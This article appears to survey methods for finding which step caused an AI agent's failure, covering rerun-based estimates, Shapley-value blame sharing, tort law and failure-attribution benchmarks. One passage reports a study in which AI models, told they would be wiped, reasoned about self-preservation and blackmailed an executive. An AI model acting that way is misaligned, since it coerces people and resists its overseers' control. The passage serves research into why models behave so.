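The point of no return is the first step from which the prefix value stays low. To certify it, the researchers require a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that value of at most 0.15. If all of 24 continuations fail, the bound is about 0.10. The agent may therefore still have a small chance of success after a certified point of no return.

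Measuring every step of a long run would be expensive, so Shen and colleagues concentrate the continuations where the value seems to fall:

1. Run 8 continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, test the midpoint and keep halving the interval until the drop lies between two consecutive steps. Do this for up to three intervals.
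3. Raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. Look for the point of no return, using 24 continuations at each candidate step.

They applied this to 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B. Each run needed 331 continuations on average, about 55 of them to check steps that language models had labelled as mistakes. In one run, the agent was fixing a fault in a plotting library when a file search at step 6 led it to the wrong part of the code. Nine of the 32 continuations started from before the search succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started from after it.

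Only 17 of the 47 runs were what Shen and colleagues call cliffs, where one step accounts for at least half the total fall in value. The other 30 lost value over many steps. In 35 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, usually when it was reading files. An investigator who starts from the first bad edit may therefore be looking too late in the run.

The exact step is still hard to find. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it picked the right step in 28% of trials and came within three steps of it in 47%. With 32 continuations, an estimated value of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.08, and several drops may be almost equally large. It seems safer to report a range of steps than a single one.

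The definition also counts running out of steps as failure, which happened in 31% of all continuations. For ten runs, the researchers repeated the first stage with a full allowance of steps from every point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four. A late drop may therefore reflect too few steps left to recover from an error, which matters if the real agent had no such limit.

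### Choosing the comparison

Both methods compare the recorded action with whatever the agent would usually have done. An investigator may instead want to know what a correct action would have achieved. This requires a second set of reruns, as Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, explain. They put a replacement action into a failed run and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, and subtract:

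P(success | replacement) − P(success | original action)

The second term is needed because agents sometimes recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at random steps of 62 failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though the researchers had already excluded runs that often recovered from the first irreversible action. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), starting again without advice, with up to three attempts, repaired 6.90% of 536 failures, while a method that gave the agents criticism repaired 3.73%.

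Under a rule that ignores this, almost any step can count as a cause. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) treat a step as causal if at least one of three proposed corrections turns failure into success. An evaluator could apply that rule to the maintenance run by trying three new wordings of the irrelevant log entry, with new random draws after each. Each attempt would save the data with probability 0.7, so at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. The rule makes more sense for the programming problems in their study, where they could rerun the code deterministically. On the other three benchmarks, they predicted the outcomes instead of executing the steps.

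The choice of comparison makes a large difference to the two maintenance errors:

| Comparison | Skipped backup | Wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded loss against a redrawn step (Shah) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Drop in prefix value (Shen and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Correct action against the original, fresh luck afterwards (Canale and Soulis) | 0.30 | 1 |
| Correct action against the original, same luck | 1 | 1 |

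In the third row, the backup scores 0.30 because it raises the chance of keeping the data from 0.7 to 1. The drop is smaller (0.21) because the agent already skips the backup 30% of the time. The errors have equal values only in the last row, which can't be calculated without the noise terms.

Correcting a step can save a run even if the trouble began at an earlier one. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could save the run. In one of their recorded runs, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. With a better email at step 43, all five continuations succeeded in most tests, compared with one of five with the original. Looking up an order at step 34 also helped, with three successes against none. These results are useful to whoever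 has to repair the agent, but they don't establish which step to call the root cause.

### An agent with a bad habit

An agent that nearly always makes the same mistake looks almost harmless when compared with its own usual behavior. Suppose the maintenance agent makes each error 99% of the time, so it loses the data in 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of runs. Redrawing the whole run has an effect of only about 0.02, and each error has a drop of about 0.01. But a backup would save the data every time. Compared with the original action, making the backup has an effect of 0.99 and choosing the right folder has an effect of 1.

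Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving such cases out. They ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks and took the failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. It never solved 28 of the others. They call a task doomed if the agent solves it at most one time in eight, and say that no particular step can then be blamed for the failure. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide when to restart an agent, but it would be a poor defence in court, because the worse an agent usually behaves, the less any single decision seems to matter.

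When an agent makes an error habitually, the investigator can force a correct action or hand the run to another model. If a model that makes each error 30% of the time takes over from the start, the chance of loss falls from 98% to 9%. But someone has to decide which action was correct or which model is a fair standard.

### The model that finishes the run

The answer also depends on which agent continues the run after the change. A strong model may recover from an error that a weaker one could not, so the same error looks less important when the strong model finishes the run. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested this on 60 failed runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text simulation of household tasks. For each run, they chose the correction, from several possible ones, that had the best results in five continuations.

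Corrections selected using the small model's own continuations raised its chance of success by 0.82, while those selected using continuations by the larger Qwen2.5-14B raised it by only 0.57. Even 20 continuations by the larger model were no better than one by the small model. In a separate set of 30 failures, the two models' continuations led to the same choice of where to intervene 32% of the time. Two halves of the small model's own continuations agreed only 62% of the time, so much of the disagreement between the models was noise.

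A newer version of the same model can be an even worse substitute. Liao and Liang trained the small model further on successful corrections and used the result to choose corrections for the original. This lowered the original's success probability by 0.55 to 0.60. The trained versions often did not need the help the original needed, so they could not distinguish good corrections from useless ones. A company that updates its agent after an incident should therefore keep the old version for the investigation.

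### Resampling written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluator can rerun them from any sentence of it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, which averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that replaced it with a new one, and compared the final answers. Their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

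D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)]

where P(a) is how often the model gives answer a after a different sentence, and Q(a) is how often it does so after the original. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

A redrawn sentence may just reword the original, so Bogdan and colleagues counted only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning. When the maintenance agent redraws step 1, it skips the backup again 30% of the time. If the evaluator discards those cases with the same filter, the comparison becomes one between having a backup and not having one. In principle, this solves the problem of the bad habit. But an agent that skips the backup 99% of the time would make one in only about 1 in 100 redraws, so an evaluator would need around 5,000 redraws to get 50 useful ones.

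Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations. In a simpler test, in which the researchers stopped the model early and made it answer, calculations had appeared more important. They explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer and still follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan.

An idea that the evaluator deletes may come back a few sentences later. Deleting it once then seems to have little effect, even if the idea was essential, just as stopping the assassin once does not save the victim when the assassin has two chances. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore delete the idea again whenever it returns. They define an idea's resilience as the number of deletions needed before it stops returning, and they measure a sentence's importance using only continuations in which its idea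 never reappears.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as that the assistant's survival came first, stopped reappearing after about one to four deletions. Removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. All kinds of sentence had looked about equally important under the ordinary measure, which lets deleted ideas return.

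This is evidence that the written statements about survival did not drive the blackmail in these runs. The models may still have had a survival motive, since a motive could influence a model without appearing in its text, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge.

They also compared two ways of adding a thought, such as a doubt about the plan. Inserting a sentence they had written themselves usually changed the rate of blackmail little. The rate changed much more when they sampled sentences from the model at that point and kept one that expressed the doubt. An investigator who edits a transcript by hand and sees no change may only have shown that text the model would not have written has little effect on it.

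Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They copied longer and longer parts of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. As the copied part grew, the model usually became gradually more likely to choose the wrong answer.

### How many reruns are enough?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran 50 continuations from each step of mathematical reasoning to measure how the step changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer. In one solution, the model suggested at two steps that there might be a mistake. The first step made no difference, but at the second the model found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Testing every step of a long run creates a multiple testing problem. If 300 steps are each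 tested separately at the 5% level, about 15 will seem to matter even if none do.

Du and colleagues instead treat the chance of success as a series of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, which lets them pool the continuations within each stretch. They count a jump only if they are at least 95% sure it is larger than 0.1. The method suits sudden failures, but it would miss many of the gradual ones that Shen and colleagues found, because a run's chance of success can fall to zero through drops smaller than 0.1.

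Rare harms need far more runs. The number of continuations in each of two groups is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In the original maintenance example, the skipped backup raised the chance of loss from 0.09 to 0.30, which takes about 52 runs in each group. Telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 in each, or 47,000 in all. Bjarnason and colleagues used 60,000 runs for their whole study of randomness.

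Early errors are especially hard to detect by rerunning the agent. Suppose the maintenance agent skips the backup half the time but deletes the wrong folder in only 2 of every 1,000 runs. The chance of data loss is 0.001 at the start, 0.002 after the agent skips the backup, and 1 after it also deletes the folder. A few reruns show the effect of the deletion, but showing the effect of the skipped backup takes 47,000. An investigator with a normal budget would find only the deletion, even though avoiding either error would have saved the data.

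A test that needs fewer runs is to force the wrong deletion in every rerun and vary only the backup. The data then survive if and only if there is a backup, so a handful of runs is enough. This test turns Halpern and Pearl's idea of a contingency into an experiment. It shows that the backup would have saved the data given the deletion, but not that the agent would still have deleted the wrong folder after making a backup. If making the backup halved the chance of that mistake, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, detecting this would again take about 47,000 runs.

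## How can the effect be divided among steps and agents?

Redrawing one step at a time gave effects of 0.91 and 0.70 for the two errors in the maintenance run. These add up to 1.61, but the chance of loss rose by only 0.91 during the run. Dividing a repair budget or a bill for damages requires shares that add up to a fixed total. The usual way to calculate them is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

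### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value treats the contributors as players who join a group one at a time. A function v(S) gives the total that any set S of players produces. Each player's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. With n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

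For an agent's run, the players are the steps. Shah defines v(S) as the probability of harm when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws all the others. In the maintenance run this gives four values, because holding the report fixed never changes anything:

| Errors held as recorded | Probability of permanent loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Skipped backup only | 0.30 |
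| Wrong deletion only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Whichever of the two errors joins first, the skipped backup or the deletion, adds 0.21 to the chance of loss, and the other then adds 0.70. Each error comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455, and the report gets 0. The shares add up to 0.91. The remaining 0.09 is the chance of loss before the agent had done anything, so no recorded action gets a share of it.

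*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes another way to reach the same numbers. The dividend of a set of players is what the set produces beyond the dividends of its smaller subsets, and the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the set. Here the players are the two errors. Each error alone raises the chance of loss by 0.21, and the two together raise it by 0.91, so their combination adds 0.49. Each error gets its own 0.21 plus half of the 0.49, for a total of 0.455.

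Why divide it this way? Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, rely on a proof by H. Peyton Young that only the Shapley value has all of these properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amounts to every set get equal shares.
- Monotonicity: if the situation changes and a player adds at least as much to every set as before, its share does not fall.

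### Estimating the shares from reruns

A three-step run has only eight sets of steps, but a run of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰, or more than a quadrillion. Shah therefore samples some of the orders:

1. Put the steps in a random order.
2. Let the agent redraw every step, and estimate the probability of harm from K reruns.
3. Hold the steps at their recorded actions one by one, in the chosen order, and estimate the probability again after each.
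4. Record how much each step added.
5. Do the same with the order reversed, then with new random orders, and average the results.

Averaging each order with its reverse reduces the noise, because a step that joins early in one joins late in the other. In the maintenance run, any one such pair gives 0.455 for each error, apart from the randomness of the reruns.

Shah also does new reruns every time the same set of steps comes up. Reusing the old estimate would take fewer reruns, but it would repeat the same errors in every order and make the result look more certain than it is. Shah avoids another common shortcut, stopping once the estimate is close to the total, because it could skip an important late step.

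On Shah's artificial run with two errors, the method assigned the errors shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third step a share of about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. This match is weak evidence for the method, because the amounts in each order always add up to the last estimate minus the first, however badly the method divides them. The individual shares are a better test, and they are also close to their exact values.

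The cost is still high. With 50 steps, 20 orders and 20 reruns per estimate, an evaluator needs about 20,000 runs.

### Four results for the same two errors

The table compares the Shapley value with three measures from earlier sections. All four give the report 0.

| Measure | Skipped backup | Wrong deletion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Change in risk in order of time | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
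| Single-step resampling | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Chockler–Halpern responsibility | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These methods disagree because they measure different things. Tracking the change in risk in order of time shows someone monitoring an agent when the danger grew. Single-step resampling gives the chance that restarting from each step would have saved the data, which helps an engineer decide where to restart. The Chockler–Halpern degrees are both 1 because correcting either error would have been enough to save the data. The Shapley value divides the whole increase in risk among the errors, and it suits someone who sees no reason for an error's place in the sequence to affect its share.

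Many people do see a reason to prefer one order, because the backup step came first and half of the orders in the average put it second. A defender of the Shapley value can reply that these are only the orders in which an analyst holds the actions fixed, and that every rerun still goes forwards in time. An asymmetric Shapley value instead averages only over orders that respect causal order. In the maintenance run, only one order of the two errors qualifies, so the result is again 0.21 and 0.70. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) cites a theoretical study by Kelen and colleagues, which found that asymmetric values give counterintuitive results outside a restricted class of models.

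### How the log divides the run

Treating steps symmetrically creates a problem because someone must decide what counts as a step. Suppose the log records the wrong deletion as two entries, the decision to delete the folder and the mechanical execution of the command. Holding either entry as recorded is enough to delete the wrong folder, so whichever is held second adds nothing to the effect.

The skipped backup now comes before both entries in only a third of the orders. It adds 0.21 in those and 0.70 in the rest, so its share is

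(0.21 + 0.70 + 0.70)/3 = 0.537

The decision and the execution get 0.187 each. The run is the same, but the deletion's total has fallen from 0.455 to 0.373, and the skipped backup is now the larger cause. With nine such entries for the deletion, its total would fall to 0.259. A company that designs the logs could therefore reduce its own component's share by recording that component in more detail.

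The change in risk in order of time avoids this weakness, because it gives the decision 0.70 and the execution 0 however many entries follow. An analyst who prefers the Shapley value can first merge all the entries that carry out one decision. Merging is easy for a command and its execution, but harder when an agent writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it acts. The analyst should settle the rule for merging before seeing the shares.

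### What the agent would otherwise have done

The equal shares of 0.455 also depend on the two errors being equally likely. In an earlier variant of the example, the agent skips the backup half the time but deletes the wrong folder in only 2 of every 1,000 runs. The Shapley values are then about 0.25 for the skipped backup and 0.75 for the deletion. The rarer error gets a larger share because the method compares each recorded action with what the agent usually does, and the deletion differs more from the agent's usual behavior.

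For the agent that makes each error 99% of the time, each error's share is only about 0.01. If the analyst instead compares the recorded actions with correct ones, the loss occurs only when both errors are made, so each error gets a share of 0.5 regardless of how often the agent makes it.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, show how much this baseline matters by calculating the shares for a successful 13-step run in a small grid world, where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. When the baseline was an agent that moves at random, almost every step got similar credit, since one wrong move would have spoiled the run. When the baseline was an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them too. Both results are correct for their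 baselines, so a share means little unless the analyst names the baseline.

Li and colleagues also keep some of the random outcomes from the recorded run. The agent repeats its recorded action if an earlier change leaves it in the same state as in that run, and otherwise draws a new one. Shah's method repeats the recorded action of a held step even when the state is different, which can force an agent to do something that no longer makes sense, such as deleting a folder it never created.

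But redrawing in every new state works poorly for an agent that reads its whole transcript. Suppose the log entry at step 1 counts as a separate step, its wording affects nothing, and a redraw always changes that wording. Every new wording is a new state, so the agent chooses the folder again and usually gets it right. This rule assigns 0.37 to the skipped backup, 0.27 to the deletion and 0.27 to the irrelevant wording, which gets 0 under Shah's method.

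The rule comes from assuming that luck in one state is independent of luck in any other. It does less harm in the paper's own experiments, which have few states and where a changed run can return to a recorded state. Li and colleagues also have a different purpose. They use the shares to train agents, so they need the shares to be right on average.

### Causes outside the agent

A method that examines only the agent's steps will divide the whole effect among them, even if something else was at fault. Sharma tested this in a simulation of payment systems that sometimes lose, delay or reorder messages. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so Sharma could repair a single message and replay the rest exactly.

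In one case, a customer had paid for a $24.99 order, but the confirmation never reached the payment processor. The agent kept checking, found nothing and escalated the case, and the merchant ended up $28 worse off than it should have been. Two of the seven faults in the messages contributed to the loss: the lost confirmation and a change in the order of messages from the bank. Repairing either one would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley value assigns $14 to each. An analysis of the agent's steps alone attributes all $28 to the agent's failure to ship the goods at once.

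Sharma planted faults in the messages in 365 cases, and the agent-only analysis attributed all of the resulting loss, $114,383.40, to the agent. Sharma points out that this analysis was certain to do so, and the experiment measured the cost of the mistake. Repairing what the analysis identified recovered none of the money.

Sharma's own split also depends on an order. Sharma first repairs all the messages, counts any fall in the loss as the infrastructure's part, and then compares the agent's policy with the best available one. Shipping at once would also have avoided the $28 loss, so an analyst who corrected the decision first would attribute all of it to the agent. An analyst who treated the decision and the two faults as three equal players would assign $9.33 to each. Sharma clears the agent because it had no evidence at that point that the money had arrived. That is a good reason not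 to blame the agent, but it does not show that the agent's decision made no difference.

Shares can also be negative. One program shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and the faults reduced its losses overall because they sometimes hid a misleading message. An engineer can interpret a negative share, but it is unclear how a court should treat one.

Repairs often don't require the full division. Sharma also searched for the smallest set of messages that removed the loss when repaired together. The search averaged 2.3 replays per case, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley value, and also found the planted faults every time. Repairing one message at a time failed in all 70 cases where two faults were each enough to cause the loss.

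### Blame among several agents

When agents work as a team, the players can be the agents. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) use the Shapley value to divide a team's shortfall, the difference between its expected score and the best score it could achieve. For any group of agents, v is how much the expected score would rise if that group chose its best policies while the others kept theirs. This method deals with average performance, unlike their 2022 definition of actual causes, which applies to a single run.

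The Shapley value can penalize an agent for doing better. Suppose a planner sends a plan to a worker. The team scores 10 if the worker follows a good plan, 0 if it follows a faulty one, and 2 if it ignores the plan and does a simple version of the job. The planner sends a faulty plan.

| Worker's choice | Score | Shortfall | Planner's blame | Worker's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
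| Ignores the plan | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The worker does as well as it can given a bad plan, and its blame rises from 1 to 4. Because it ignores the plan, a better plan alone would not have helped, so reaching 10 now requires both agents to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can rule out such results if it also distributes the whole shortfall, treats equal agents equally and gives no blame to agents that never make a difference.

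One way out is to blame each agent for whatever it could have gained by changing its policy alone. This never punishes an improvement, but the total can be far too high or too low. In one of their simulations, four agents all made the wrong choice, and the team would have succeeded if at least m of them had chosen differently. The definitions give these totals as a share of the shortfall:

| Agents who had to change (m) | Shapley value | Gain from changing alone | Average participation |
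|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |

Average participation is a compromise that takes the possible gain of every group, divides it equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages over all groups. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall, and the method does not penalize an improvement as long as the same agents can still make a difference. However, it assigns very little blame when success requires many agents to change, which is when a team's failure is most clearly a joint one.

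Investigators may also have to estimate the agents' policies from limited data. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that no agent should get more blame because of this uncertainty. They name this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To follow it, they give each agent the lowest blame it would get under any plausible set of policies. In their simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame. The cautious method never did, but it assigned less and less blame as the uncertainty grew.

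### Effects that pass through other agents

An action may cause harm directly or through other agents' responses to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduced agent-specific effects, which measure the part of an action's effect that passes through a chosen set of agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses these effects to divide the effect of a single action between the later agents and the environment.

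Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In the recorded run, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment failed. The calculation keeps the run's luck fixed:

1. Infer the noise terms from the recorded run.
2. Replace ventilation with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) at step 10, and let everything after it follow. The treatment succeeds with probability 0.82.
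3. Restore ventilation at step 10, but make the clinician and the AI act from then on as they did after the change. The treatment succeeds with probability about 0.374.

The recorded treatment failed, so 0.374 of the effect passes through the later decisions. The other 0.446 passes through the patient's condition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the effect of 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. For each set of agents, those in the set act as they would have after the change, while the others repeat their recorded actions. Measuring each agent's part separately would not work, because the parts may not add up to the total effect. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions, their sum differed from the total by as much as 95%.

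In the sepsis case, the AI's later responses account for more of the effect than the clinician's. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could not have been expected to predict the AI's responses. If so, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10 instead of all of it.

The split between agents and environment again depends on which the analyst changes first. Triantafyllou and colleagues define the environment's part as what remains after the agents' part. Suppose the patient would have recovered only if both the condition at the next step and the later treatment had been different. Changing only the later treatment would not have led to recovery, so this method assigns the whole effect to the patient's condition. An analyst who changed the condition first would assign the whole effect to the later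 treatment. In their simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a case where the parts, measured separately, did not add up to the total effect.

The paper divides the environment's part among the patient's successive states without using the Shapley value. It argues that time gives the states a single natural order, so there is no need to average over other orders. The same argument could apply to an agent's steps. All of these figures depend on assumptions about the noise terms, and the paper suggests that bounds could replace the figures where those assumptions are doubtful.

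### Sharing a bill for damages

Courts have to divide a loss whenever several people caused it together. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, treat this as a game whose players are the wrongdoers, where v(S) is the damage that a group S would have caused without the others. A division is acceptable if no group pays less than the damage it would have caused alone or more than the damage its participation added. Game theorists call the set of acceptable divisions the core.

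Ferey and Dehez apply this to injuries that happen one after another. Suppose three people cause successive damage of d₁, d₂ and d₃, and that none of the later damage would have happened without the earlier wrongs. The Shapley value is then

first person: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3

second person: d₂/2 + d₃/3

third person: d₃/3

Nobody pays for damage that occurred before they acted. A judge can replace the equal fractions with weights that reflect how badly each person behaved. In these sequential cases, the acceptable judgments are exactly those that some set of weights produces.

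The same arithmetic appears in *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, a total of £81,947, and the hospital trust for the other 75%, or £84,006. If the court had split the second amount equally, the bank would have owed £109,949 and the trust £56,004.

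The American Law Institute recommends a similar procedure in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The court first divides the damage by causation as far as it can and then divides the rest by responsibility.

Suppose that in the maintenance run, one company's agent skipped the backup and another company's agent deleted the folder. Neither act alone would have caused any permanent loss, and each added the entire loss when combined with the other. On causation alone, the court could therefore accept any division of the loss, from none to all of it for either company. The Shapley value with equal weights assigns half to each, but any departure from that depends on the court's view of fault.

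If two people each start a fire and either fire alone would have destroyed a house, no judgment is acceptable, because each person should pay at least the loss they would have caused alone. For each of them that is the full loss, so together they would pay twice the damage. The Shapley value still assigns half the loss to each person.

Fair shares may not give people the best incentive to be careful. Ferey and Dehez note that, under some economic models, the person who caused the first injury should pay d₁ + d₂ and the second person d₂, a total greater than the victim's loss. They accept this trade-off between fairness and incentives, and suggest that courts could choose, from the acceptable judgments, the one that creates the best incentives.

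Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, are more optimistic about the Shapley value when people act at the same time. Suppose the house is worth 100 and each person could prevent their own fire for 30. Under the but-for test, neither pays if both are careless, so neither gains by being careful alone. Under the Shapley value, each pays 50 if both are careless, so it is worth spending 30 on care. If one of them is careful, the other would pay the full 100 for being careless and so has an even stronger reason to take care.

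This is consistent with the example of the worker who was blamed for ignoring a faulty plan. Lando and Schweizer assume a negligence rule, under which a person who takes due care owes nothing. The worker's blame rose because the standard was the best the whole team could have done. A court that asked only whether the worker had acted reasonably given the plan would not have held it liable.

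## Can a reader of the transcript find the decisive step?

Rerunning the agent or computing Shapley values can take thousands of runs. Many investigators instead read the record of the failed run, or have a language model read it, and name the first mistake that explains the outcome. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes such a review of 263 failures, which gave each failure one main label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported.

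The usual form of the task comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Its decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *DeFA*). In one run, a team had to count the films that two top-ten lists shared. At step 12, one agent found a table with one of the rankings. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film in tenth place and used the eleventh instead, and at step 19 the team answered five when the right number was six. The benchmark labels step 16 as decisive because the table found at step 12 was correct and the answer at step 19 only repeated the error.

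In 2025, the best method in the Who&When study named the labelled step in only about 14% of runs, and *AgenTracer* reported that the reasoning models of the time were generally below 10% accurate. Newer models are not much better at finding the step by reading alone. When Deng and colleagues gave three recent models the whole transcript at once, the models named the exact step in 15–18% of runs, although they came within three steps of it in 61–73%. The researchers' own method, which first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, named the exact step in 52.7% of runs with the best of the three models.

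Some answers marked wrong may be defensible, because a careful reader could name a step that is decisive under one test but not under another. In the maintenance run, the skipped backup is the decisive step under the Who&When definition, since it is the earliest mistake and correcting it would have saved the data. Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in the chance of success, which in this run is the wrong deletion.

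### Planted errors

*Who&When Pro* (2026) gets its labels by planting errors instead of asking people to find them. Its 12,326 failures come from runs that originally succeeded. The researchers replay each run exactly up to some step, plant an error there and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only the runs that then fail, and use the planted step as the label.

Scores are much higher on these cases. On 300 of the text runs, the same three models identified the exact step 68–72% of the time just by reading the transcript, and Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3%.

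But planted errors can be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step from its words alone, so it can't detect that an agent claims to have a book it never found. It still picked the planted step in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games and, using only the written reasoning, in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system. Given the whole transcripts of the text-game runs, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59%.

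The text-game runs gave away the planted error in a second way, because it was the last step with written reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

Nobody plants the errors in a real incident. Xu and Gao compared planted and natural errors on another benchmark, AFTraj. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each got 50.3% of 163 failures right, but the classifier did better on planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). Most of the natural failures came from one type of task, which may explain part of the difference.

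Planting an error also doesn't guarantee that it is the only cause. Suppose a researcher takes a run in which the maintenance agent made a backup and changes it so that the agent skips the backup. In 30% of attempts the agent then deletes the wrong folder by itself, and the researcher keeps those runs with the label "skipped backup". A colleague starts from a run in which the agent skipped the backup but chose the right folder, plants the wrong deletion, and labels the run "wrong deletion". The two transcripts contain the same two errors but have different labels, so no reader could get both right. Who&When Pro's official scoring accepts more than one answer for some runs, which may cover some such cases.

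### Always naming the last step

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step, whatever the transcript contains. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on sets of failures where the step labelled as decisive usually comes last.

The reason is how people write the labels. Naagarajan and Streif collected 596 failures of agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. For each failure, they looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In the maintenance run, that would be the wrong deletion. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have fulfilled the customer's request. The label for these failures is, by convention, the point where the agent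 gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run.

On the failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content of the run. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on the failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems clearly beat it on other sets.

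### Labels against the measured chance of success

Shen and colleagues used 15,576 continuations to measure how the chance of success changed during 47 failed coding runs, and compared readers' answers with these measurements. Four language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read each transcript and named the first mistake, or answered that there was none. A person with a software engineering background did the same for 30 of the runs, without knowing how they had ended.

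| Position of the named step | Four models | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| No mistake found | 26 | 7 |
| Total answers | 188 | 30 |

The models named the decisive step, defined as the one where the chance of success dropped most, in only 7 of 188 answers. This test is demanding, because even Shen and colleagues' own procedure usually missed the exact step in simulations. A fairer test is whether the chance of success fell at all at the named step. It did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps the models named (66%), or at the steps named in 5 of the 10 human answers that the researchers measured.

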